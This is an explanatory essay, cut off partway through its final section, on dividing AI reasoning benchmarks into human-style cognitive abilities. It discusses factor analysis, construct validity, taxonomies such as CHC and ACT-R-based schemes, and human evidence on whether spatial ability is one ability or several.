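# Splitting AI Reasoning Tests by Human Cognitive Abilities

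## What it means to split reasoning into abilities

Tests of reasoning in artificial intelligence (AI) usually produce a single score, the share of questions that a system answers correctly. Splitting reasoning into abilities replaces that score with several, one for each narrower capacity, such as reasoning about positions or about the order of events. Psychologists have been working on such divisions of human thought for over a century, and AI evaluators now borrow them. An ability here is a capacity that shows in performance across many different tasks, and a taxonomy sorts abilities into named kinds. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text and can then answer questions. Evaluators test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

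### What a single score hides

Suppose that Model A answers 28 of 40 reasoning questions correctly, a score of 70%. Model B also gets 28 right, so in a ranking the two tie. Both models are invented, and so is the test, which has ten questions at each of four levels. ("Level" is only a name here. Nothing yet shows that one level is harder than another or builds on it.)

- Attribute questions turn on a property of single objects, such as colour, size or number: if two red stars, two green moons and two blue squares belong together, which card joins them, two black dots or three red stars?
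- Spatial questions turn on position, orientation or containment: if the cup is left of the plate and the plate is left of the fork, on which side of the fork is the cup?
- Sequential questions turn on order, or on a state that changes step by step: if a lamp is off and someone presses its switch three times, is it on?
- Conceptual questions turn on categories or roles, under a rule that survives a change of surface features: doctor is to patient as teacher is to whom?

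| Level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Spatial | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sequential | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Conceptual | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Total | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

Model A makes seven of its twelve errors on spatial questions, while Model B makes eight of its twelve on sequential ones. Model B is therefore the better choice for help with floor plans, and Model A for keeping a running stock count. The six-question gap at the spatial level is hard to attribute to chance, but the one-question gap at the attribute level is too small to be meaningful with so few questions.

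DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on an American mathematics examination. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that this average gives no informed estimate of the model's success on a particular question, even one that is plainly very easy or very hard. They propose comparing a system's level on each of several abilities with the level the question demands. In their example, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the question demands level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2. Comparing averages would instead predict success, since the system's mean level is 2.25 and the mean demand is 1.25.

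*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 61.2% defined what they measured as a composite, or something with several parts. The paper recommends identifying the parts and measuring each one separately.

The table above proves less than it seems to. If the forty questions were sorted into four groups by length, or by the writer's initial, some groups would still have lower scores than others. Model A's 3 out of 10 is evidence of weak spatial ability only if those ten questions depend on an ability that other spatial questions also require and sequential questions do not. Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model.

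### How psychologists infer abilities from scores

Nobody can observe an ability directly, so psychologists give many tests to many people and compute the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation near 1 means that people who do well on one test also do well on the other, and a correlation near 0 means that the two results have no linear relation. Ten tests produce 45 correlations, which are too many to take in by eye. Psychologists summarise them with factor analysis, looking for a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations. A test's loading on a factor is the strength of the relation between the two.

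The arithmetic is short, and Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, a lecture chapter on statistics, goes through it in full. Put every score on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that one factor F lies behind two tests:

score on test 1 = 0.7 × F + e₁

score on test 2 = 0.6 × F + e₂

The loadings are 0.7 and 0.6. The terms e₁ and e₂ represent influences specific to each test, such as its wording, luck on the day, or a skill the other test does not need. Under the model's assumptions, these leftovers are unrelated to F and to each other. On this scale, the correlation between the tests is the average, across all the people, of the product of their two scores. Multiplying out gives four terms. Three contain a leftover and average to zero. The fourth is 0.7 × 0.6 × F², and since F² averages 1, the predicted correlation is 0.42.

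A textbook chapter on psychological measurement, *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, does the same with six tests whose loadings run from 0.9 down to 0.4. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.7 accounts for 49% and leaves just over half unexplained, while a loading of 0.6 accounts for only 36%.

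Now suppose that the two tests correlate 0.57, in a sample large enough to rule out chance. The single factor F explains 0.42 of this, so the tests must share something else that accounts for the remaining 0.15. A second factor, uncorrelated with F, would account for it if the tests loaded 0.5 and 0.3 on that factor, because 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the contributions of uncorrelated factors add up.

The second factor may be spatial ability, or it may be something else the two tests share, such as a multiple-choice format, questions presented as pictures, or long and confusing instructions. The arithmetic is the same in every case. Researchers name a factor afterwards by looking at which tests load on it, so the name can be wrong.

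### The general factor, and what factors are not

When every test in a set loads on a single dimension, psychologists call that dimension a general factor, and in research on people they write it *g*. The idea goes back to Spearman's (1904) *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, which found that schoolchildren's marks in different subjects all correlated with one another, in a pattern that suggested a single factor. If one factor explains all the correlations, then for any four tests, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 multiplied by the correlation between tests 3 and 4 must equal the correlation between tests 1 and 4 multiplied by the correlation between tests 2 and 3. For the textbook's first four tests, 0.72 × 0.42 and 0.54 × 0.56 both equal 0.3024, because each product contains the same four loadings.

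Spearman found that such equations roughly held for school marks and concluded that a single general intelligence must exist. Shalizi rightly calls this conclusion fallacious, because although a single factor would produce the equations, they can also hold without one. In larger and more varied sets of tests, the equations later failed by more than sampling error could explain, and the psychologist L. L. Thurstone responded with a version of the method that allows several factors. Roughly that version is still in use, and it gives the idea of separate abilities a statistical basis. A general factor and narrower factors can exist together, as in the example where 0.42 comes from one source and 0.15 from another. Evidence for *g* therefore does not refute a taxonomy of narrower abilities, but it does make one harder to justify, because each narrow score must be shown to add information beyond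 *g*.

A factor may not be a thing in the head that produces the scores. Godfrey Thomson showed this in the 1910s with a model that has no general ability, only a huge pool of small, independent causes. Each test draws on a random selection from the pool. Two tests that each draw on many causes will share some of them, so their scores correlate, and the correlations look just as though one factor had produced them. Thomson checked this by hand with a deck of cards and 5,220 rolls of dice. Shalizi repeated the exercise in software with 500 hidden causes, 11 tests and 50 simulated people, and the standard check of fit did not reject a one-factor explanation.

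Another difficulty for any scheme with named parts is that an analyst can rotate two or more factors, much as a cartographer can redraw a map with a different direction at the top. Rotation changes every loading but fits the data equally well. Correlations can therefore support the claim that a set of tests involves two dimensions without settling whether those dimensions are "spatial" and "sequential" or two blends of them. Researchers have to choose partly on the basis of theory.

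### Construct validity

This is why a good statistical fit is never enough on its own. Psychologists call the remaining work construct validation. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), by two of its members, later explained the idea at length. The paper describes a construct as a characteristic that psychologists suppose people have and expect to show up in test results. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the intended construct and nothing else.

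In their hypothetical example, a questionnaire's scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat when they fail. The scores also correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety now seems the better interpretation, and the near-zero correlations support it as much as the high ones do.

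Psychologists call the two halves of this evidence convergent validity (tests of the same construct correlate) and discriminant validity (they correlate less with tests of other constructs). Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies both to mathematics benchmarks. Models that do well on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, should also do well on the much harder FrontierMath. But if MATH scores correlate no more strongly with FrontierMath scores than with geography trivia scores, there are no grounds for speaking of a separate mathematical ability, even though the models are recognisably solving mathematical problems.

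For the four levels, the requirement is that two spatial tests in very different formats, such as a street described in words and a grid of rotated shapes, should correlate with each other more than either does with a sequential test in its own format. Without the same-format condition, the comparison is worth little, because tests that share a format can correlate for reasons unrelated to spatial reasoning. This is a practical concern, since Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a particular output format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

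Cronbach and Meehl note that when two tests of a supposed ability fail to correlate, that result alone cannot show whether one test is flawed, the other is flawed, or the supposed ability is not a single ability.

### Tasks, abilities and mechanisms

Much confusion about AI reasoning comes from failing to distinguish between tasks, abilities and mechanisms. A task is what the system has to do, such as answering a grade-school word problem with a number. An ability is the capacity the task is supposed to test, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning, and it should show on other tasks too. A mechanism is the internal process that produces the answer.

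Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use addition to distinguish task performance, ability and mechanism. A system with a giant table of memorised sums can answer every sum in the table, but it lacks the ability to add because it fails on new ones. A system that has learned a general procedure for adding has the ability, even if its procedure is nothing like the one people use. Success on a task therefore does not establish that a system has the ability, and different mechanisms can produce the same ability.

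*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that failing one test does not disprove a capacity, just as passing one does not establish it. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments by Hu and Frank on whether models are sensitive to grammar. One method is to ask the model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Another is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. The comparison often gives better results. The question also requires the model to judge sentences explicitly, which is not part of tracking grammar.

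Most ability taxonomies for AI deliberately leave out mechanism. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework with ten broad faculties, describes what a system can accomplish but not how. This is sensible for a measuring instrument because it lets evaluators compare very different systems. The drawback is that a label like "spatial" brings with it an expectation, based on people, about which tasks go together. If a model solves some of those tasks by one process and the rest by another, its performance on some may not predict its performance on the others, as it would in people.

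### The two assumptions

Giving a model four ability scores instead of one assumes that the four abilities are distinct in people. Spatial tests, for example, must share something, besides the general factor, that sequential tests lack. Only data on people can show this, because tests with different labels may not measure different abilities.

The evaluator also assumes that the distinction carries over to models, which is a separate and less secure claim. Factor analysis works on differences between test-takers. If everyone in a population had the same spatial ability, no spatial factor would appear, however much they all relied on that ability. A factor therefore describes a population, and language models are an unusual one. Kearns gives three reasons for doubt. First, companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Second, the set of existing models changes fast.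 Third, models differ in size, meaning the number of adjustable values inside them. Larger models score higher on most tasks, so an apparent ability may be little more than an effect of size. Unlike human populations, models also tend to fall into families of near-relatives. This matters because, as Shalizi explains, a population made of two clusters can produce the same correlations as one continuous factor.

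Zhou and colleagues also warn that the factors depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks are analyzed. The data already give some cause for concern, since Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one general factor behind the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Even Burnell and colleagues, who build on human categories, think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to artificial systems.

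If the abilities are distinct in people but not in models, the table for Model A and Model B still shows which questions each model got wrong, so a buyer whose work consists of questions just like those can use it. But Model A's results on ten spatial questions no longer justify predicting how it will do on an untested spatial task.

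## Choosing a taxonomy

An evaluator who wants several reasoning scores must decide what to call them and which questions count towards each. Most borrow their categories from psychology, which offers several sets. Some come from correlations among people's test scores, some from surveys of what cognitive scientists study, and some from theories of how the mind processes information. A set's origin affects what a score can mean and which category a question falls under. Mentally rotating a shape, for example, counts as visual processing in one published set and as working memory in another.

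### Correlations among people

The best-tested taxonomy of human abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy that psychologists built from about a century of factor analysis. It is named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, and its present form is based on Carroll's 1993 survey of earlier studies. The general factor, *g*, is at the top, above broad abilities that include fluid reasoning (solving new problems with little help from learned knowledge), comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned), visual processing, working memory and processing speed. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones. For instance, fluid reasoning covers induction (discovering a rule from examples) and general sequential reasoning (drawing conclusions from stated premises).

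*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) counts nine broad abilities and about 70 narrow ones. Other versions of the theory have different numbers because, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes, researchers keep reorganising it.

CHC has a practical attraction for AI evaluators, which is that tests already exist for most of its abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used it to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. One of the authors, Kevin McGrew, is a leading developer of CHC theory. They derive ten components from CHC's broad abilities and give each a weight of 10%, so that a system's total runs from 0 to 100%. They reported these scores for two OpenAI models, both of which newer models have since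 overtaken:

| Component (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
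| Total | 27% | 57% |

On-the-spot reasoning is their name for fluid reasoning. Four of its ten points are for induction, two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want), one for planning and one for adaptation (noticing that an unstated sorting rule has changed). GPT-5 lost three points, two on induction and one on adaptation.

The induction points show how coarse the scoring is. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver picks the figure that completes a grid of patterns. Each set comes in a picture format and a verbal format. For each format, they average the system's percentile relative to people across the two sets. An average below the 50th percentile earns no points, an average from the 50th up to the 90th earns one point, and an average at the 90th or above earns two. GPT-5's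 two points out of four could therefore mean that it reached the 90th percentile in one format and fell below the 50th in the other, or that it scored between the 50th and 90th in both.

Only some of the paper's reasoning tests are established human tests, although the paper presents its method as giving AI systems the test batteries that psychologists give people. The established tests include Raven's matrices and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is used for the adaptation point. For deduction, theory of mind and planning, the passing marks are scores on datasets that AI researchers assembled, such as 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a collection of logic questions. A century of research on human test batteries does not show that LogiQA measures the same ability as a psychologist's deduction test.

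In people, fluid reasoning strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests, which would be a reason to give it more than a tenth of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten abilities equally because that correlation may not hold in AI systems. This is reasonable, but it means they use CHC's list of abilities without relying on the correlations that produced it. They also concede that other weights would be defensible and that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall and 0% on long-term memory storage, which would leave it unable to retain anything new. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

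Other evaluators borrow less of the theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* keeps five broad domains and merges verbal knowledge, auditory processing, and reading and writing into a single language domain. *CDT* (2025) adapts the hierarchy to language models by dropping non-linguistic abilities and specialist knowledge, then adds classifications by subject and by type of task. Such cuts are often sensible, since a text-only model cannot be tested on auditory processing. But the evaluators chose these lists themselves, and nobody found the five domains or the set of linguistic abilities by factor analysis.

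*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* raises the more basic objection that applying a framework for biological minds to artificial systems may be a category error. This is a good objection to treating a CHC profile as describing a model's internal organisation, but a weaker one to using CHC as a checklist of what educated adults can do. A definition of human-level AI requires only the checklist.

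### Surveys of cognitive science

The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues also has ten categories, but it draws on a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. Eight of the categories are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (directing behaviour towards goals). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they require several basic faculties at once.

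The appendix to the framework divides reasoning into five parts:

- Deductive reasoning draws certain conclusions from premises.
- Inductive reasoning draws general conclusions from particular cases.
- Abductive reasoning looks for the most likely explanation.
- Analogical reasoning uses what is known about one situation to draw conclusions about a similar one.
- Mathematical reasoning covers calculation, including basic arithmetic and algebra.

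The framework puts much of what most people would call reasoning outside its "reasoning" faculty. Problem solving includes fluid reasoning, as well as spatial, temporal and causal reasoning about everyday situations. Planning and working memory are executive functions, and concept formation is part of learning. An evaluator who tested only the "reasoning" faculty would have no spatial questions and no Raven's matrices.

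The framework leaves mechanism aside, but in defining reasoning, Burnell and colleagues add that automatic pattern matching would not typically count. An evaluator can't apply that exclusion by looking at answers alone, and so has to either ignore it or collect evidence about how the system reached them.

Burnell and colleagues leave three things out of their taxonomy, though they think all three are worth measuring. Response speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Propensities, such as a willingness to take risks, concern what a system tends to do, not what it can do. Creativity is hard to judge objectively, although the taxonomy includes some of its ingredients, such as cognitive flexibility. They add one ability that people do not have, the direct perception of text, since a language model receives text without seeing or hearing it. They hypothesise that the ten faculties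 cover what a highly general system needs, which could be true even if scores on them did not form ten separate factors.

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, used textbooks and handbooks to build a later, larger scheme that also orders its domains. It has 14 domains with 91 subskills, in three layers. Perception, attention and memory form the bottom layer. Reasoning is in the middle layer, along with emotion, theory of mind and two kinds of language competence. Planning, creativity, moral reasoning and three other domains form the top layer. Fang and colleagues placed each domain according to how early it develops in children and which other abilities it relies on, giving more weight to the second when the two disagreed.

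If the layers held for language models, an evaluator who saw a failure in planning would know to check memory and attention first. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not validate these dependencies. They also describe "ability inversion", in which a model does well on tasks that people find advanced but remains unreliable on elementary ones such as counting. Such a model does not follow the order in which children develop, so the layers are best treated as hypotheses.

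### A theory of mental processing

Another option is to start from a theory of how thinking works. ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is a cognitive architecture, meaning a general account of the parts of the mind and how they work together on a task. Cui, Jiang and colleagues, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), used ACT-R and related work to derive five capabilities, which they split into 16 operations:

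- Goal setting covers identifying a task and breaking a goal into parts.
- Declarative knowledge retrieval covers factual recall and episodic memory.
- Procedural rule execution covers classification, following rules, logical deduction, causal reasoning and mathematical computation.
- Association and analogy covers free association, analogy and inductive reasoning.
- Metacognitive monitoring covers self-checking, judging whether an answer is reasonable, correcting errors and updating working memory.

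Reasoning is not a category here. Deduction belongs to one capability and induction to another, and there is no spatial category at all.

Cui and colleagues reused some existing questions, rewrote others and created the rest, for a total of 10,110 in each of English, Chinese and Spanish. Four experts in cognitive science then judged whether each item called on the intended operation and no other. Their agreement was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and only items on which at least three experts agreed were kept. This is a useful check on the labels, but it does not support the paper's further claim that the capabilities are orthogonal, or independent of one another, which concerns how scores vary across test-takers. Cui and colleagues tested four models, two of them both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode, and these six sets of results are far too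 few to establish that 16 operations vary independently.

The design also makes the scores less independent of each other. The evaluators test the four metacognitive operations by reusing questions from the other operations. After a model answers, they prompt it to reflect, rate its confidence and revise. Cui and colleagues accept that these scores depend partly on how good the model was at the original task.

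Some results suggest that a score can measure something other than the labeled ability, even when the label fits the item well. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, got 24.7% of the English classification questions right, but 85.6% of the Chinese ones and 86.6% of the Spanish ones, which were machine translations of the English. A model's ability to classify should not more than triple when the questions are translated, so something in the wording of the prompt or the scoring of the answers seems a more likely cause.

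The inductive reasoning test shows a difficulty with any taxonomy based on process. It adapts a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which the solver must discover a hidden rule about three numbers. The model can propose up to 20 triplets, is told after each one whether it fits the rule, and then states the rule. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-Plus averaged 5.36 proposals in English before a correct answer and found the rule 26.8% of the time. With the mode on, it averaged 0.32 proposals and found the rule 46.3% of the time. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift from induction to superficial pattern matching. It could also mean that the model considered and rejected hypotheses in its reasoning before proposing any triplets. In either case, the model did better while mostly skipping the procedure that was meant to display the ability.

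### A mixed scheme for visual puzzles

*Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines CHC with theories of visual processing. Its benchmark, CogSense-Bench, has 1,000 multiple-choice questions for models that accept images as well as text. Three of the benchmark's five dimensions correspond to broad abilities in CHC: fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence (the use of learned knowledge) and visuospatial cognition. The other two are mental simulation (predicting how something will change) and visual routines (searching an image through a series of simple operations).

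Li and colleagues filled these dimensions with questions from eleven existing datasets, and some of the placements are debatable. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how a coloured grid changes. Li and colleagues report that it was meant to measure fluid intelligence, but they put it under mental simulation. They also split Bongard problems, in which the solver finds what a group of pictures has in common, placing those with realistic scenes under crystallized intelligence and those with abstract line drawings under visuospatial cognition. The task is the same in both, and Li and colleagues use the same prompt for both to generate worked solutions for training.

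Visuospatial cognition and visual routines each rest on a single dataset, so a low score could reflect either the ability or the quirks of that dataset. Li and colleagues trained a small model on separate questions from the same sources. Its crystallized score rose from 34.8% to 76.6%, while its visual routines score rose only from 40.9% to 41.9%. This difference doesn't establish that the dimensions measure separate abilities, because any two sets of puzzles in different formats might also respond differently to training.

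Twenty volunteers averaged 88.4% on a sample of 100 questions. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored 40.3% on the full test, with 60.0% on mental simulation and 29.3% on fluid intelligence. The older model o3 scored only 4.7% on fluid intelligence. Most of those questions are matrix puzzles, which usually have eight options, so random guessing would get about 12.5% right. Weak reasoning alone does not easily explain a score so far below chance. o3 may have declined to choose, or answered in a format that could not be scored correctly.

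### What each scheme leaves out

| Scheme | Origin of the categories | Number | Where reasoning sits | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CHC theory | 10 components | One component, with visual reasoning separate | Movement and touch |
| Burnell and colleagues | Research across cognitive science | 10 faculties | One basic faculty, plus much of problem solving | Speed, propensities, creativity |
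| Fang and colleagues | Textbooks and handbooks | 14 domains, 91 subskills | One domain in the middle layer | Fine motor control |
| Cui and colleagues | ACT-R and related theories | 5 capabilities, 16 operations | Split between rule execution and analogy | Any spatial category |
| Li and colleagues | CHC and theories of vision | 5 dimensions | Spread over all five | Working memory, speed |

The schemes differ widely in how they treat working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total. Burnell and colleagues classify it as an executive function, and Cui and colleagues put the updating of working memory under metacognition. Li and colleagues leave out both working memory and processing speed because, they argue, these measure capacity or pace, not reasoning. They add that in a language model these quantities mostly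 reflect engineering choices, such as the length of the context window, the amount of material the model can take in at once.

The argument is convincing for speed but less so for working memory. The same model runs faster on better hardware, and Burnell and colleagues exclude speed from their faculties for much the same reason. A long context window gives the model access to a list of numbers, but does not ensure that it can reverse the list, delete an item and keep track of the result. GPT-5 earned both available points for working memory with text but only one of four with images. Context length does not easily explain that gap, although some of the visual tasks also required the model to edit pictures or follow a film. An evaluator who drops working memory also risks measuring it without noticing, because some reasoning questions require the solver to remember several facts.

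### Sorting by the content of the rule

Unlike all of these schemes, the four levels in the running example sort questions by what their rules are about. CHC groups tests by whether the same people tend to do well on them. Within fluid reasoning, its narrow abilities differ by type of inference, so finding a rule is one ability and applying given premises is another, regardless of what the question is about.

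The two principles group rules differently. A single Raven's test can include rules about size, position and progression. CHC counts all of them towards fluid reasoning, while the four-level scheme would divide them among three levels. Some rules are hard to assign to one level. One CogSense-Bench puzzle shows rows of shapes that vary in size and shading from left to right. Its rule concerns the shapes' properties, which suggests the attribute level, but it also concerns their order.

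None of the other schemes was designed with the four sample questions from the opening example in mind, but their definitions indicate roughly where each question would go:

| Sample question | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute: which card joins the group? | Induction | Inductive reasoning | Inductive reasoning |
| Spatial: on which side of the fork is the cup? | Deduction | Spatial problem solving | Logical deduction |
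| Sequential: is the lamp on after three presses? | Working memory | Working memory or temporal problem solving | Rule execution |
| Conceptual: doctor is to patient as teacher is to whom? | No separate category | Analogical reasoning | Analogy |

The comparison reveals a flaw in the sample questions. The attribute question requires the solver to discover a rule, while the spatial question gives premises and requires a deduction from them. If a model did well on the first and badly on the second, it could be weak at spatial reasoning or at deduction. To tell which, an evaluator would need questions that require each kind of inference at every level, which makes eight groups instead of four.

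The four-level scheme assumes that the question about the cup and a picture of a rotated shape both belong at the spatial level, but it has no body of evidence of its own to support grouping them. The scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues separates them, classifying the cup question as deduction and the rotated shape as visual processing.

In CHC, "general sequential reasoning" means deduction, not reasoning about order or changing states. If an evaluator cited CHC research on sequential reasoning to support the sequential level, the evidence would be about a different ability.

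### Criteria for choosing

CHC has by far the strongest evidence of these taxonomies because it rests on a very large body of human test data. That data supports the categories, but not every task later assigned to them. For example, the research behind fluid intelligence gives no support for placing ARC-AGI under mental simulation. An evaluator should therefore ask separately what justifies the categories and what justifies assigning these particular questions to them. Neither question has been answered yet for the four levels.

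A broader claim requires a taxonomy that covers more abilities. A claim about general intelligence needs something like the ten components or the ten faculties, and four levels of reasoning would be far too few. Even a long list of categories can hide narrow testing. Fang and colleagues used AI models to classify 15,934 papers on language models from four major conferences between 2023 and 2025. Reasoning was a direct subject of 21.3% of the papers, while six of the 14 domains, including theory of mind and moral reasoning, were each a direct subject of fewer than 2%. Of the papers on attention, 99.3% dealt with selecting relevant information and only 21.9% with sustaining attention over time, so a benchmark could claim to cover attention and leave most of it untested. Reasoning was more evenly covered, with deduction in 67.7% of the papers on reasoning, induction in 63.0%, and analogical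 and relational reasoning in 54.4%.

A category is testable if someone can write questions that depend on it and on little else. Composite faculties such as problem solving do not meet this standard by definition, and metacognition is difficult to test because it always operates on some other task. The four levels have an advantage because anyone can read a question and say what its rule is about. If independent readers disagree on where questions belong, the categories need clearer definitions before anyone tests a model. Even when readers agree, a solver may reach the answer in a way the writer did not foresee. The difficulty of the questions also matters. In the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, every model scored zero for exact accuracy on breaking a goal into parts, in all three languages, so that measure cannot distinguish the models, however well the theory justifies the category.

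The purpose of the evaluation should settle most of the remaining choices. Someone who wants to track progress towards human-level AI needs a broad range of abilities and a comparison with people. A developer who wants to know why a model fails at multi-step tasks may learn more from operations like those of Cui and colleagues, because they correspond to steps in the work. For a company choosing a model for legal or medical questions, the subject classification in *CDT* may matter more than any division of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues insist that testing a system on the actual job is still essential. The four levels suit a narrower decision, such as the earlier choice between Model A and Model B for floor plans and stock counts. For that buyer, measuring hearing, social cognition and long-term memory would require more testing and probably not change the choice.

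## Checking whether the abilities are distinct in people

Psychologists have not organised their reasoning tests around attribute, spatial, sequential and conceptual rules, so evidence on whether these four levels are distinct in people has to come from tests they designed for other purposes. That evidence is fairly good for the spatial level but limited for the other three.

### Carroll's division of reasoning

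The broadest evidence on the parts of reasoning is John Carroll's 1993 survey, on which CHC theory builds. Carroll reanalysed test scores from earlier studies. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* (Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell, 2017) puts the total at 450 datasets. Carroll found a general fluid ability and suggested that tests of induction and deduction measured it best. The third part of fluid reasoning is quantitative reasoning, which *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes as reasoning about mathematical relations.

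Carroll also called deduction "sequential reasoning", referring to the steps that lead from the premises to a conclusion. He counted continuing a series of letters as induction, even though the letters form a sequence, because the solver must find the rule.

Carroll found that people's scores on the most characteristic induction tests all reflect one narrow ability, whatever the rule is about. This is awkward for the four-level scheme, because his list of these tests has examples from every level. Classification tests often depend on the properties of objects, as attribute questions do. In the "locations" test, the rule governs where a mark goes in a row, which makes it spatial. Letter series are sequential, and concept formation and verbal classification are conceptual.

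Carroll's categories also group the sample questions from the opening example differently from the four-level scheme. The cup and lamp questions both count as deduction, although one is spatial and the other sequential in the four-level scheme. The doctor and teacher question counts as induction, like the card question, because the solver has to work out how the first pair is related.

Carroll's results do not rule out finer divisions. A factor can appear only if a study includes several tests that share something. If a study has only one series test, anything specific to series ends up in the part of that test's scores that the factors don't explain. A researcher who gave people five series tests and five classification tests might find a division that earlier studies could not have detected.

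However, Kyllonen and colleagues cite research finding that fluid ability and *g* are identical or nearly so. If that is right, most of what reasoning tests have in common is general ability, which leaves little for a narrow score to add. Narrow scores can still be useful. Niileksela and colleagues pooled more than 47,000 correlations from the manuals of 122 published test batteries and found that general sequential reasoning (deduction) consistently predicted skill in mathematics. Nobody has comparable evidence for a score on attribute rules or on rules about order.

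### One spatial ability or several?

Psychologists have studied spatial ability far more, but they still disagree about how many parts it has. Uttal, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *How Can We Best Assess Spatial Skills?*, note that recent proposals range from one factor to 25. They surveyed 48 researchers, who between them named 170 spatial tests and sometimes disagreed about what a test measured. Some thought the Paper Folding Test, in which people imagine unfolding a sheet of paper that has been folded and punched, measures visualisation, while others thought it measures "transformational ability".

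The older view is that people have a few separate spatial abilities. Kaufman (2007) reports that factor studies often find two: visualisation (mentally rotating and manipulating objects) and orientation (keeping track of space relative to one's own body). Other researchers find three by separating mental rotation from more complicated visualisation and adding spatial perception. Carroll had five, including two for recognising incomplete or hidden figures that later studies could not reliably tell apart. The three-part view is still common among people who write tests for schools. *Development of a spatial skills test for 4th grade primary school students* (2026) treats visualisation, relations and orientation as the components that researchers examine most often.

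*A dissociation between mental rotation and perspective-taking spatial abilities* (Hegarty and Waller, 2004) is a much-cited case for a split. Hegarty and Waller distinguished imagining an object turning from imagining a scene from another viewpoint, and found that the two abilities were separable regardless of how they tested people. But the two factors correlated at 0.81, so each accounts for about 66% of the variation in the other. Bar-Hen-Schweiger and Henik (2024), in *Looking beyond seeing*, added a third factor for transforming a mental image in other ways. Frick and Pichelmann (2023), in *Measuring Spatial Abilities in Children*, compared rotation with perspective taking at primary-school age.

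The opposing evidence comes mainly from one research group studying British twins. *Rotation is visualisation, 3D is 2D* (Shakeshaft, Rimfeld and colleagues, 2016) argued against separating rotation from visualisation. *Spatial ability or spatial abilities?* (Rimfeld, Shakeshaft and colleagues, 2017) used ten different tests, and *Evidence for a unitary structure of spatial cognition beyond general intelligence* (Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues, 2020) added six more.

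| Study | People | Spatial tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hen-Schweiger and Henik | 133 students | 7 | Three factors, correlating 0.62 to 0.84 |
| Frick and Pichelmann | 96 children aged 6 to 9 | 4 of rotation, plus perspective taking | One rotation factor, to which perspective taking is only weakly related |
| Rimfeld and colleagues | 1,367 pairs of twins aged 19 to 21 | 10, none of navigation | One factor, accounting for 42% of the variance |
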